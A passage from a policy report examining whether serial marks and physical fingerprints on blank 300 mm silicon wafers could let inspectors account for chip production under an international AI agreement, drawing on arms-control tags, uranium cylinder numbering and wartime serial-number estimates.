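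ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), a standard from the UN's aviation agency, defines a signed two-dimensional code for visas and other documents without a microchip, but states that the code does not provide "any protection against cloning".

The T7 symbol has no room for a signature, and a larger rectangle might not have enough. The largest of the six rectangular Data Matrix sizes in a GS1 (2022) table, 16 by 48 cells, holds 47 bytes, but ICAO's recommended signature needs 64.

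A supplier could fit a weaker protection into the existing eight-character serial. Five characters could be a running number, and the supplier could calculate the other three from it with a secret key. This would leave about 60 million numbers, and a forger who invented a serial would get the last three characters right once in 46,656 tries. Inspectors would need the key, or the supplier's help, to check a serial. Alternatively, the supplier could leave the mark alone and sign the shipping list, where space is not a problem.

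SEMI's anti-counterfeiting standards also use unpredictable codes. SEMI first published T20, its specification for authenticating semiconductors and related products, in 2008. An authentication body issues a code for each product, and prospective buyers can ask whether the code is genuine. Circuits Assembly's *New SEMI Standards Counter Fake Chips* explains that such codes cannot prevent copying but can reveal it.

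Two later standards build on T20. T21, SEMI's *Specification for Organization Identification by Digital Certificate Issued from Certificate Service Body* (2012), identifies companies rather than objects, and SEMI now lists it as inactive. T22, SEMI's *Specification for Traceability by Self Authentication Service Body and Authentication Service Body* (2012), adds a log of checks made as products move through distribution. It also allows "self" authentication bodies, presumably companies that vouch for their own products. A treaty could not give that role to a company under inspection.

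The public summaries of T20, T21 and T22 do not mention blank wafers. T20 doesn't list T7 or any other SEMI standard as a reference, so it has no formal link to the wafer mark. Circuits Assembly says the procedures could extend to other types of products, and a wafer supplier could probably adopt them voluntarily.

The signed data in ICAO's visa code describe the visa's holder, so a code copied onto someone else's visa does not match the person presenting it. A signed wafer record could expose copies in the same way if it included a measurement of natural features that a forger could not reproduce on another wafer. Such features are called an intrinsic fingerprint.

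### How a solar company matched wafers without marks

The solar industry has recognised wafers by their natural features in production. In the early 2010s, the solar cell maker Calisolar wanted to trace each finished cell to its place in the original ingot without marking the wafers. It used multicrystalline silicon, which solidifies as many separate crystals, or grains. The grains reflect light differently, so each wafer has a visible pattern.

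Calisolar cut each ingot into 25 blocks, called bricks, and sliced the bricks into wafers. A machine then separated the wafers, moved them through a cleaning bench in eight lanes and merged the lanes into one. This could mix wafers from three bricks and lose their order. Calisolar recovered the order with a system from Intego, a company that makes machine-vision equipment:

1. A scanner recorded which bricks entered the separating machine.
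2. A camera photographed every wafer after the lanes merged, and the system gave each one an arbitrary serial number.
3. Software reduced each grain pattern to a compact file and calculated how closely any two patterns matched.
4. Because neighbouring slices have almost identical grains, the software could sort the wafers back into bricks and put each brick in order.

A second system matched finished cells to the original wafers. This was harder because acid texturing, which roughens the surface so that it absorbs more light, removed much of the contrast between grains. Each later step lowered the match score further. In a published example, Calisolar compared one wafer after each process step with images of three freshly cut wafers, and the correct wafer always gave the best match. Calisolar reported that the system could find the right wafer for each cell, but did not publish an error rate.

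The results were good enough to find faults. On one ingot, most of the lower-quality wafers came from four bricks, and the records showed that the same wire saw had cut all four. Without the matching, the engineers would have known only that about 2,500 wafers were lower quality.

Under a treaty, the system would also have to detect deliberate substitutes, which Calisolar had no reason to expect. The similarity between neighbouring slices made sorting possible, but it would also make neighbours the best substitutes for each other. The example with three wafers suggests that software can still tell neighbours apart, but an inspector would need results from thousands of wafers.

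The method does not transfer to 300 mm chip wafers because they are single crystals with no grain boundaries, so their surface looks uniform to a camera. Solar researchers have tried laser marks on single-crystal wafers instead. In *Laser Marking of Solar Cells*, Krieg, Rajsrima and Rein (2011) tested Data Matrix codes measuring 0.8 by 3.2 mm and checked the finished cells for damage.

Another method from the solar industry marks the silicon before slicing. Vision Systems Design's *Smart camera inspects solar wafer codes* describes a laser that cuts lines along the side of a 600 mm bar, so that every slice has a pattern like a bar code on its edge. The pattern identifies the bar, and a sawtooth line presumably shows where in the bar the slice came from. On a chip wafer, edge rounding would remove such shallow lines.

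### Fingerprints on paper and in chips

Research on other materials shows that a usable fingerprint must differ more between two objects than between two readings of the same object. Shahandashti and Hao helped develop a method of photographing the random arrangement of fibres in paper by shining light through it. Software turns the image into a 2,048-bit code. If the bits were independent, the codes of two unrelated sheets would differ in about 1,024 places, and nearly always in more than 900. An inspector could then accept up to 500 differences caused by wear or a poor photograph and still almost never confuse two sheets. Real bits are not fully independent, so the actual margin is smaller.

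Any such method can reject the right object or accept the wrong one. If it accepted the wrong wafer once in a million comparisons, searching a database of 10 million wafers would produce about ten false matches. Checking a wafer against only the record for its serial would carry a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A fingerprint would therefore work best alongside the supplier mark, which the inspector can use to find the record to check.

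Laser methods examine the surface instead. *Surface fingerprint laser surface analysis*, a guide from the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), describes the approach and gives one example, a label with a coating that shrinks into random wrinkles as it dries. A special reader compares the wrinkles with a stored record. Laser light that hits a rough surface scatters into a pattern of bright and dark spots, called speckle, which depends on the exact shape of the surface. A polished wafer is so smooth that it reflects light like a mirror, leaving much less speckle to measure.

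Chips have their own fingerprints, known as physical unclonable functions. The MIT AI Hardware Program (2026) explains that tiny random differences in manufacturing make every chip distinctive. These differences are in the finished circuits, so a blank wafer does not have them.

Blank silicon may be too uniform for a wafer to be recognised by its own features. Liu, Farhadi and colleagues (2025) write in *Nanoscale Silicon Fingerprints for Counterfeit Prevention in Microchips* that silicon processing is now flawless down to a few nanometres, which makes natural randomness hard to find. They create random features on purpose instead.

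### What might survive on a 300 mm wafer

Two patent applications propose fingerprints for wafers themselves. IBM's *Advanced Wafer Security Method Including Pattern and Wafer Verifications* (Leobandung, Boye and colleagues, 2020) suggests measuring the peaks and valleys in a 100-by-100-micrometre patch on the back of the wafer. The roughness could be natural, or a laser could add a random pattern that looks natural. A fab's customer would measure the patch before sending the wafer to the fab and again during and after production.

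IBM's inventors expect etching and scratches from handling to change the surface. They suggest using several patches, letting peaks shift by 1 to 5 micrometres, and accepting a match of 70 to 90 percent. The application includes no test data, so it is unclear how often a genuine wafer would score below 70 percent or a different wafer would score above it.

*Secure One-Time Wafer Identification in Split Manufacturing* (2024) covers wafers that move from one fab to another partway through production. The application calls letters and numbers on the back "easily forged". It proposes identifying each wafer from photographs of metal grains, scratches left by electrical test probes, and irregularities on the bevelled edge. The second fab compares its photographs with those from the first, then adds layers that make the old fingerprint impossible to recover.

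The next table shows what probably happens to each feature. The last column is inferred from how fabs process wafers, except in the row on metal grains and probe marks.

| Feature | Present on a blank wafer? | Likely fate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the back | Yes | Etching, films and scratches alter or cover it |
| Irregularities on the edge | Yes | Films cover them, and cleaning may alter them |
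| Exact positions of the laser dots | Yes | They stay until the fab or packaging firm grinds the back |
| Fine shape of the laser dots | Yes | Films blur it |
| Metal grains and probe marks | No | Later layers cover them |
| Electrical differences between circuits | No | They stay with the chip |

Laser dots look the most promising, because a hole 58 micrometres deep should outlast roughness measured in nanometres. But the dots may not vary randomly enough to tell wafers apart. If a laser places its dots with the same small errors every time, those errors identify the laser and not the wafer. Along with other traces of re-marking, the errors could still expose a copy made on a different machine, but not one made by the original supplier. Etching after marking also gives every hole similar flat walls and may remove much of the random detail the laser left.

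Zhang and colleagues' 2022 reading tests did not check whether dots made with the same settings differed enough to identify a wafer.

No published test appears to have followed any of these features on a 300 mm wafer through a full production run. A useful test would measure the same wafers before and after processing, and compare them with others marked by the same laser. It would also need many wafers, because even if 1,000 all matched their original records, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent, or 30 false alarms per 10,000 wafers.

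A fingerprint could be of some use to inspectors even if it lasted only until the fab began processing the wafer. The supplier would measure each wafer before shipping and sign the result together with the serial. Inspectors would repeat the measurement just before processing, so the fingerprint would only have to survive packing and transport.

Suppose a fab had replaced 200 wafers out of 10,000 with clones, and each measurement took five minutes. Checking every wafer would take about 830 hours, but checking 150 at random would take 12.5 hours and have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one clone. The inspectors would not need to find the missing originals, because each clone would fail to match the supplier's measurement. But they would have to watch the wafers until they entered the first tool, and the check would not reveal a second wafer that the supplier had secretly sent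 elsewhere.

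## Serial numbers in arms control and nuclear safeguards

Inspectors have read serial numbers on missiles, bombers and containers of uranium, but no treaty has required them to count wafers. Even without inspectors, Allied analysts in the Second World War used serial numbers to estimate how many tanks Germany was making.

### Missiles and bombers

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Missiles on mobile launchers were hard to count because they could be moved and hidden, so the treaty required a unique identifier on each one. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty, defines the identifier as a non-repeating production number that the inspected country applies "using its own technology".

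Missiles that left the factory after the signing carried the number on both the first stage and the launch canister, the tube that holds the missile. The owner had to declare which first stage was in which canister. Inspectors normally read the number on the canister. They could read the one on the first stage only if it was visible without opening the canister, or when the missile was taken out for destruction.

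START I also placed monitors at factory gates. Before a new missile left a monitored factory, the owner had to tell the monitors its serial number. A copied number alone would not have got an extra missile past them. For wafers, the equivalent checkpoint is the supplier's shipping dock. Wafers have an advantage over missiles because the company that applies the serial is usually not the fab under inspection.

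New START, in force from 2011, extended the identifiers to submarine missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, an identifier could never change, and the owner had to copy a missile's identifier onto its canister and onto or near its launcher. Inspectors could read the identifiers during up to 18 inspections a year, but the annex does not provide for reading them at a factory gate. Copying them could be awkward, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) record a discussion of how to put a submarine missile's number "directly on" its launcher.

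Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of START I and New START. But these systems combined serial numbers with declarations, satellites and on-site inspections, so their record does not show how much the serial numbers contributed.

### Turning a limit into a ban

*Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) explains why identifying individual weapons helps to enforce a limit on their number. If inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December, they cannot tell whether the country has 120 missiles, because some may have moved between visits and been counted more than once.

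Suppose the treaty allows 100 missiles and the inspecting side issues exactly 100 tags. A single missile found anywhere without a valid tag is evidence of a violation. The tags turn the limit into a ban on untagged missiles, so inspectors no longer need to see every missile at once.

Fetter and Garwin give an example with 100 illegal missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area and has a 20 percent chance of finding any missile there. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one illegal missile within two years is about 80 percent, however many legal missiles there are.

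Tagging works only if the owner can't copy a tag, fool the tag reader or move a tag to another weapon. A permanent tag on a tank's fender would be of little use, because the owner could unbolt the fender and use it on one tank after another. Fetter and Garwin suggest tagging the turret, which is valuable and hard to remove.

They also doubt that inspectors would often find an untagged missile, since a cheater would delay or refuse the inspection first. Tags also cannot reveal a hidden stockpile, a problem for which Glaser, DeLand and colleagues see "no silver bullet" in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (2016). But if untagged weapons can't enter declared sites, a cheater needs a separate secret system to store, repair and test them.

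For wafers, the suppliers' lists could replace the tags. Any blank wafer whose serial number was missing from the lists would be a violation, and a hidden fab that couldn't divert listed wafers would need its own secret source of silicon. The lists would have to include every legitimate wafer, even reclaimed wafers with new marks. Otherwise, a fab could explain away an unmarked wafer as an old test wafer. Fetter and Garwin describe the same difficulty with a limit on soldiers, where an armed man without a tag might be a police officer.

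### Tags that resist copying

Production numbers are easy to copy, so US weapons laboratories developed tags that are hard to copy. Gonzales (2010), of Sandia National Laboratories, describes one called the reflective particle tag, made of shiny particles of the mineral hematite in a clear adhesive. The particles settle at random, so each tag produces unique patterns of reflections when lit from different angles. Inspectors could photograph the patterns and compare them with a record. The United States demonstrated the tag to Soviet negotiators in 1989. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, defeated an early version, and Sandia improved the design.

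The negotiators nevertheless settled on plain production numbers. The START I annex gives no reason, but weapon owners had grounds to object to tags. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* notes that a host country may reject ordinary tags on warheads over concerns about safety and intrusiveness. The paper revisits Sandia's Buddy Tag, which stays separate from the warhead. During a short-notice visit, inspectors check that tags and warheads match. Fetter and Garwin also warned that tags could delay negotiations, and advised using them only where an agreement would be impossible without them.

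A fab would have even more reason to refuse an added tag. Glue and mineral particles could contaminate other wafers, and the adhesive would probably not survive a furnace at 1,000 °C. A tag could go on the shipping box instead, but Fetter and Garwin point out that an owner can take a legal missile out of a tagged canister and put an illegal one in. The box would therefore also need a seal, which would protect the wafers only until the fab opened the box.

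### Uranium cylinders

Uranium cylinders are a closer match to wafers, because thousands of nearly identical ones move between companies. Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which travels in standard steel cylinders. A full cylinder can contain enough uranium-235 for two bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. *Global Cylinder Identification and Monitoring System* (White-Horton, Whitaker and colleagues, 2013), by a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimated that fewer than 20,000 cylinders travel between plants each year. *A Distributed Ledger Technology (DLT) Approach to Monitoring UF6 Cylinders* (Gasser, 2019) gives about 100,000 more in long-term storage.

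Each UF6 cylinder has a metal nameplate with a serial that the buyer chose. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, acknowledges in *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026) that "nothing" prevents several cylinders from having the same serial. The plates are also hard to read. Charette, of the uranium company Cameco, notes that the characters need to be only 7 mm high. Companies therefore add their own numbers with stickers or grease pencil.

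Reports to safeguards authorities usually contain yet another number, which identifies the batch of uranium inside the cylinder. The sender and the receiver may give the same batch different numbers. Inspectors have to match the cylinder's number to the batch by hand.

A state could exploit these weaknesses to cheat. White-Horton and colleagues describe nine ways to divert or misuse a cylinder, and note that a state could put a duplicate nameplate on an undeclared one. Inspectors had no systematic way to detect a swapped nameplate, and Gasser reported the same problem six years later.

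Inspectors can also check the contents, and plants record each cylinder's weight and the enrichment of its uranium. A cylinder filled with something else would probably fail these checks. Such checks would be less useful for blank wafers, because weighing a substitute would not distinguish it from the original. Inspectors would need an intrinsic fingerprint to do that.

Inspectors also need to detect missing items quickly. White-Horton and colleagues found that the IAEA could take three months to a year to notice that a shipped cylinder had not arrived, and 14 months to notice that one had disappeared from a storage yard. But a small secret plant could turn low-enriched uranium from one cylinder into enough material for a bomb in as little as 30 days, so they recommended confirming arrivals within that time. Similarly, a fab can turn blank wafers into chips in weeks, so an annual stocktake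 could miss a diversion until long after the chips were made.

### A common number for cylinders

In 2011, the US government began a five-year programme to develop a better identifier for cylinders. The plan was for a standard identifier that would show signs of tampering, with readers at inspected plants and a global cylinder registry (White-Horton 2013).

Industry adopted a simpler system. After consulting about 20 companies and other interested parties, WNTI published a standard in 2017 for a number with four letters and six digits. An invented example is UREA000123, where URE stands for the enrichment company Urenco. WNTI keeps the list of prefixes, and each owner must avoid repeating a number. SEMI and the wafer suppliers divide these tasks in much the same way.

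The standard makes duplicates less likely but does little about swapped plates. Gasser describes the 2017 identifier as a stainless-steel plate with a two-dimensional barcode. In the March 2026 revision, the barcode is optional and owners can put the number on existing cylinders with an adhesive tag. The revision says welding the identifier to the cylinder would let the IAEA authenticate it, but treats this as an additional feature. A new owner may also renumber a cylinder, so inspectors would need a record linking the old number to the new one.

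Gasser proposes recording every scan in a ledger shared by the companies and the IAEA. This could reveal a missing shipment sooner, but if someone had swapped two plates, the ledger would show the wrong cylinder at every stop.

One obstacle is that companies have little reason to pay for more. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, point out that the US Defense Department got suppliers to use its item identifiers by making them a condition of business, and that a safeguards registry may have no such incentive to offer. Large chipmakers have similar buying power. TSMC, which has already standardised its wafer suppliers' packing, could probably require a particular kind of mark too.

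### Estimating production from serial numbers

Serial numbers can also reveal how much a producer makes, even if it declares nothing. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the US embassy in London began estimating German production this way in early 1943. German factories numbered their products to trace defects and manage spare parts. The analysts started with about 2,000 tyre markings and moved on to tanks, trucks, guns and rockets.

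The simplest case has a well-known formula, which *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) states for items numbered in sequence from 1. If someone sees k serials at random and the highest is m, the best estimate of the total is:

m + m/k − 1

Suppose a wafer supplier starts a new series at 1, and inspectors see the serials 1204, 3310, 5078, 7461 and 8900. The estimated total is 8,900 + 8,900/5 − 1 = 10,679 wafers. The inspectors have not seen 8,895 of the numbers below 8,900, an average of 1,779 for each serial seen. The formula assumes that the series continues for about another 1,779 numbers above 8,900.

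Five serials give only a rough estimate. If the true total were 16,200, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the five was above 8,900. With 20 serials and the same highest number, the total that leaves a 5 percent chance would be about 10,300.

In practice, each tank manufacturer had its own bands of chassis numbers and started a new block of 100 when it changed models, which left gaps. The analysts found these gaps by looking at the last two digits. For one type of tank, 37 percent of the serials fell in the first quarter of a block and only 18 percent in the last. Gearbox numbers were easier to analyze because they ran in one or two unbroken series.

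Ruggles and Brodie later compared the estimates of monthly tank production with German records:

| Month | Actual output | Estimate from serials | Other Allied intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The first estimate was 39 percent too high, but the other two were within about 10 percent. Conventional intelligence estimates were off by a factor of four to eight.

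The Allies' first estimate of V-2 rocket production from serial numbers was at least 670, but Germany had made 1,900. Many of the early rockets were test models with a separate series of numbers, and never reached the places where the Allies collected markings. A wafer supplier could hide production in the same way, by using a second series for wafers that it sent only to a secret fab.

The analysts estimated from serial numbers on components that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. The real figure was probably no more than 6,000, because the factories had run short of sheet metal for final assembly. Blank wafers are also components, so an estimate of how many a fab received would not show how many working chips it had made.

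The method would work on wafers only if the supplier numbered them in sequence, inspectors knew where the series began, and the serials they saw were a fair sample. SEMI's standards let the supplier choose the order, so a supplier that wanted to hide its output could scramble the numbers. Germany replaced tank makers' names with codes after 1940, but the chassis numbers still followed a pattern.

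Random serials make invented ones easier to catch, but they would prevent this kind of estimate. The keyed serials described earlier would also make invented ones easier to catch, and they would still allow the estimate because each contains a running number. Inspectors could test a supplier's declaration without seeing the supplier's records. If the supplier declared 8,000 wafers and a fab had one with the running number 8,900, either the declaration was false or the supplier had skipped some numbers.

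### How far the numbers were enough

The next table applies the five tests to the three cases. The last test, which concerns what a wafer became, has only a loose equivalent for weapons and cylinders.

| Test | Missiles and bombers | Uranium cylinders | German tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Met by the number, under treaty rules | Not met by old serials; met by the new number if owners avoid repeats | Met by the number within each series |
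| Stays on the item | Met by the number | Met by a welded plate, less surely by an adhesive tag | Met by the number |
| Nobody can move or copy it unnoticed | Needed gate monitors, inspections and satellites | Needs a tamper-evident plate and checks of the contents | Never tested, since the analysts had no sign of forgery to deal with |
| An outsider can check it | Needed inspectors and declared lists | Needs inspectors and matching records | Needed only captured tanks and documents |
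| Links to what the item became | Needed paired numbers and inspectors at destruction | Needs batch records and measurement | Needed dates and numbers on the parts |

Wafer accounting would involve many more items than any of these three cases. Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, thought that human inspectors alone would find it extremely difficult to monitor limits on 140,000 conventional weapons in 21 countries. At 10 million wafer starts a month, the world's 300 mm fabs could start that many wafers in about ten hours. Inspectors would have to rely on machines to read the marks and on the suppliers' records to interpret them.

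A blank wafer is also cheap. Fetter and Garwin thought a tag could reasonably cost up to a few percent of the weapon's value. A few percent of the 1998 price of a new test wafer would be two or three dollars, which might cover a laser mark but would not cover an elaborate tag. The low price also makes substitution easier, because a cheat could replace missing new wafers with reclaimed ones. Replacing a missing missile with another real one would cost far more.

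Finally, production uses up wafers. A missile keeps its number until it is destroyed, and a cylinder can stay in service for more than 40 years, though it must be inspected at least every five years if it is to be refilled. A wafer may lose its supplier mark within months during ordinary production, so a finished chip without that mark is not evidence of a violation. To extend the ban on untagged items to chips, a treaty would have to use the chip ID instead and treat any AI chip whose ID was not on the declared list as untagged.

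## Counting wafers under an AI agreement

Several proposals for AI agreements would have inspectors monitor chip production, but none of them appears to mention wafer serials. They focus on finished chips, chipmaking machines and the plants that house them. The wafer accounting scheme below was therefore put together for this report from checks in those proposals and the way suppliers and fabs already handle wafers, and nobody has tried it.

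### What the proposals would monitor

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would follow AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. They would also monitor HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor. Any production they could not track would have to stop, and the agreement's governing council could cap each year's output to prevent countries from building up reserves. The article also covers "key inputs to chip production". The example in its notes is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns.

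Scher and Thiergart list the tracking of raw materials and component parts as a possible method, rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to three years to develop. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. That doubt applies fully to blank wafers, because the same blank wafer can become phone processors or AI accelerators. They are more confident about physical inspection of fabs, which they rate as highly feasible within a year. The inspections they describe include inventory audits, and a list of wafer serials would fit naturally into such an audit.

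*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international register of the items needed to make advanced chips. The suggested entries include photomasks (the patterned plates used in printing circuits), process gases, light-sensitive coatings, quartz parts, and machines that heat wafers or bond them together. Wafers themselves are not included, but the list is open-ended, so an agreement could add them. Inspectors would track physical parts by bar codes, QR codes or radio tags. Wafers would need no new label because the T7 symbol already identifies them.

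Other proposals start later in production or measure it less directly. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum chip output from its floor area and number of lithography machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would check the location and owner of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) comes nearest to tracking individual wafers, but only after the fab has finished processing them. It calls for secure transport of the wafers to the plants that cut and package them, and would make the last holder responsible for any that went missing.

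Baker's 2023 sketch of how inspectors could verify chip accounts offers the best precedent for counting blank wafers. Inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of chip-making materials to catch a fab that under-reports its output, and would examine suppliers' sales to find an undeclared fab. Baker offers the sketch as evidence that verification is possible, not as a policy recommendation. Sales records show how many wafers changed hands, and serials would make both checks more precise by also identifying which ones.

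Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output. None of their categories is about wafers. This may be partly because the supply chain has other chokepoints. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the concentration of the chip industry an asset that governments should preserve, since new chips come from few sources and inspectors would have fewer plants to monitor.

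### Building the account

Suppose an agreement covers every plant that makes 300 mm wafers and every leading-edge fab in the participating countries. The account would work in five steps:

1. Before a box leaves the supplier, the supplier sends the inspectors the serials of the wafers in it, their measured thicknesses and the name of the receiving fab.
2. The fab reads every mark as a sorter moves the wafers into a FOUP, and reports the serials within a day.
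3. At wafer start, the fab records which of its own lot and wafer numbers goes with each serial.
4. Inspectors arrive without warning and read a random sample of marks with their own camera.
5. At the end of each month, the fab lists every serial it has received as started, scrapped, returned or in stock.

The supplier has to send its list of serials directly to the inspectors. If a fab then left a carrier of 25 wafers out of its report, 25 serials on the supplier's list would have no match. The inspectors have to reconcile the list and the report every month or so because production takes only weeks.

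The supplier and the fab each keep a wafer balance:

Supplier: opening stock + newly marked + returned by fabs = shipped + scrapped + closing stock

Fab: opening stock + received = started + scrapped + returned + closing stock

Wafers in production need another account because the fab can still break or remove them. The next table shows an invented month at a fab that starts 600,000 wafers a year and buys them all from one supplier. It ignores wafers in transit.

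| Account | Wafers to account for | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 4,000 in stock, 50,000 newly marked, 200 returned | 49,500 shipped, 700 scrapped, 4,000 in stock |
| Fab, blank wafers | 12,000 in stock, 49,500 received | 50,000 started, 100 scrapped, 200 returned, 11,200 in stock |
| Fab, wafers in production | 138,000 in progress, 50,000 started | 49,000 finished, 900 scrapped, 138,100 in progress |

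The rows balance at 54,200, 61,500 and 188,000 wafers. Accounts of nuclear material rarely balance exactly, because plants have to measure the material, and every measurement has some error. Wafers can be counted exactly, so even a difference of one means somebody has made a mistake or lost a wafer. The serials have to match as well as the totals.

The scheme would reveal how many wafers each fab starts and scraps, but not its recipes. A fab could keep the link between serials and lot numbers private and send inspectors only the daily hash described earlier.

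### How many wafers to read

The size of the sample depends on how many wafers a cheat would need. Take a die of 814 mm², the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

π × 150² ÷ 814 − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 814) ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second allows for dies that the edge cuts off. If 70 percent of the dies work, a wafer yields about 44 good ones, so 100,000 good dies take about 2,270 wafers. These would fill 91 carriers and make up 0.38 percent of the fab's 600,000 annual wafer starts.

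A single random reading would therefore miss all of these wafers 99.62 percent of the time. The chance that every reading misses them falls to 5 percent after about 790 readings:

0.9962⁷⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 790 random readings a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one of the wafers.

The die size, the yield and the size of the fab are all assumptions. If each wafer gave only 24 usable dies, the figure used earlier for TSMC's output, cheating would take about 4,170 wafers and inspectors would need only about 430 readings. A more important assumption is that the wafers are on site and the fab has misreported them, for example by keeping extra wafers off every list or recording wafers as scrapped. Reading marks inside the fab cannot find a wafer that has left. To catch those, inspectors would have to choose serials from the list of wafers supposedly on site and ask the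 fab to produce them.

The inspectors' chance also depends on how long the wafers stay on site. If production takes 12 weeks and the inspectors spread their readings evenly over the year, they would have the same 95 percent chance whether the fab processed the 2,270 wafers together or a few at a time. But if the wafers left after one week, the chance would drop to about 22 percent. Baker suggests addressing a similar problem with finished chips by making sites hold them for a minimum period before shipping them. A similar rule could keep blank wafers in declared stock for a few weeks, although the fab would have to pay for the larger stock.

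A mismatch would not prove cheating. If honest errors made one record in a thousand wrong, 790 readings would turn up, on average, 0.8 false alarms and three of the cheat's wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up each mismatch, starting with the other wafers in its lot.

Picking wafers at random would mean opening nearly 790 different carriers. At 90 seconds per full carrier, reading them would take about 20 hours a year, plus the time to fetch them. Reading all 25 wafers in each carrier would add little work and could help a great deal. If the fab had hidden one extra wafer in each of 2,270 lots, reading 31 full carriers would give a 95 percent chance of finding one. If it had instead filled 91 whole lots with extra wafers, the other 24 readings in each carrier would add nothing, so inspectors should still plan for 790 carriers.

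Smaller diversions are much harder to find by sampling:

| Good dies | Wafers needed | Carriers | Readings for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,270 | 91 | 790 |
| 10,000 | 227 | 10 | 7,900 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 1 | 73,000 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Sampling therefore becomes laborious at about the size where satellites become unreliable. Below that size, inspectors would do better to read every wafer. The fab starts 600,000 wafers a year, which fill 24,000 carriers, and a single reader could read them all in 600 hours. Inspectors could install their own reader where blank wafers enter production and use random sampling only further down the line.

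### Five ways around the account

The balance and the serial lists would expose a fab that removed delivered wafers from its stock or began processing them without reporting it, but a fab that cheated carefully would choose a method that did not change the totals.

| Method | Does the balance still add up? | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False scrap | Yes | Examining the broken pieces |
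| Cloned serials | Yes | Comparing wafers with the supplier's measurements |
| Misdeclared products | Yes | Examining the dies and their designs, and counting memory |
| Colluding supplier | Yes | Measuring ingots and monitoring the supplier's exits |
| Hidden fab | Only if its wafers come from outside the account | Tracking lithography machines and searching for the plant |

The simplest way to hide wafers is to report them as scrap. Suppose the fab normally breaks or rejects 2 percent of its wafers, or 12,000 a year. Reporting another 2,270 would raise the rate to 2.4 percent, which the fab could easily blame on a difficult new process. To counter the same trick with chips, the draft agreement treats broken or surplus chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. For wafers, the fab could keep the pieces until inspectors had seen them. The 2,270 wafers should weigh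 about 290 kg, and a piece of each should carry the supplier mark unless production has removed it.

Baker would have inspectors or cameras watch the destruction of chips, or require owners to store the chips until they were obsolete. Storage would not work for blank wafers, which do not become obsolete the way chips do.

A fab could also report working dies as scrap, which a wafer count would not detect. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic supply in 2025. At that share, the example fab would make accelerators on 72,000 wafers a year, or about 4.5 million dies. If 70 percent of those dies worked but the fab reported 67.8 percent, it could hide about 100,000 good dies. To prevent this, inspectors would need the test result for every die and would have to see the failed ones destroyed.

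To catch cloned serials, inspectors would need to compare each sampled wafer with the supplier's own measurements. At five minutes each, 790 comparisons would take 66 hours. A cheater would need 2,270 substitute wafers, and anyone with that many good unrecorded wafers could send them straight to the secret site and leave the declared ones alone. Cloning therefore makes most sense when the substitutes are worse than the originals, as reclaimed wafers often are. Reclaiming also makes wafers thinner, so thickness is a sensible first measurement.

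When a product is misdeclared, every wafer enters production but becomes something other than what the fab declared. The fab may not know that the declaration is wrong. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a Washington think tank's analysis of US export controls, reports that fabs struggled to detect customers who misrepresented the performance of their designs.

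Inspectors could begin by photographing the front of each wafer whose serial they read, to count its dies. A wafer holds 63 H100-sized dies, or about 640 phone processors of 100 mm² each. A designer could avoid this check by splitting an accelerator into several small dies, so inspectors would also need to examine what the circuits do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests inferring a chip's performance by studying its design files or taking apart finished chips.

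A fab that secretly switched products would also need many accomplices. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with hardware manufacturing experience, who said that many people at the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask, and that the standard procedure involves several approvals and leaves a paper trail. This is one person's account of normal practice, and a state could set up a special procedure for a secret product. Even so, inspectors would have documents to request and employees to interview.

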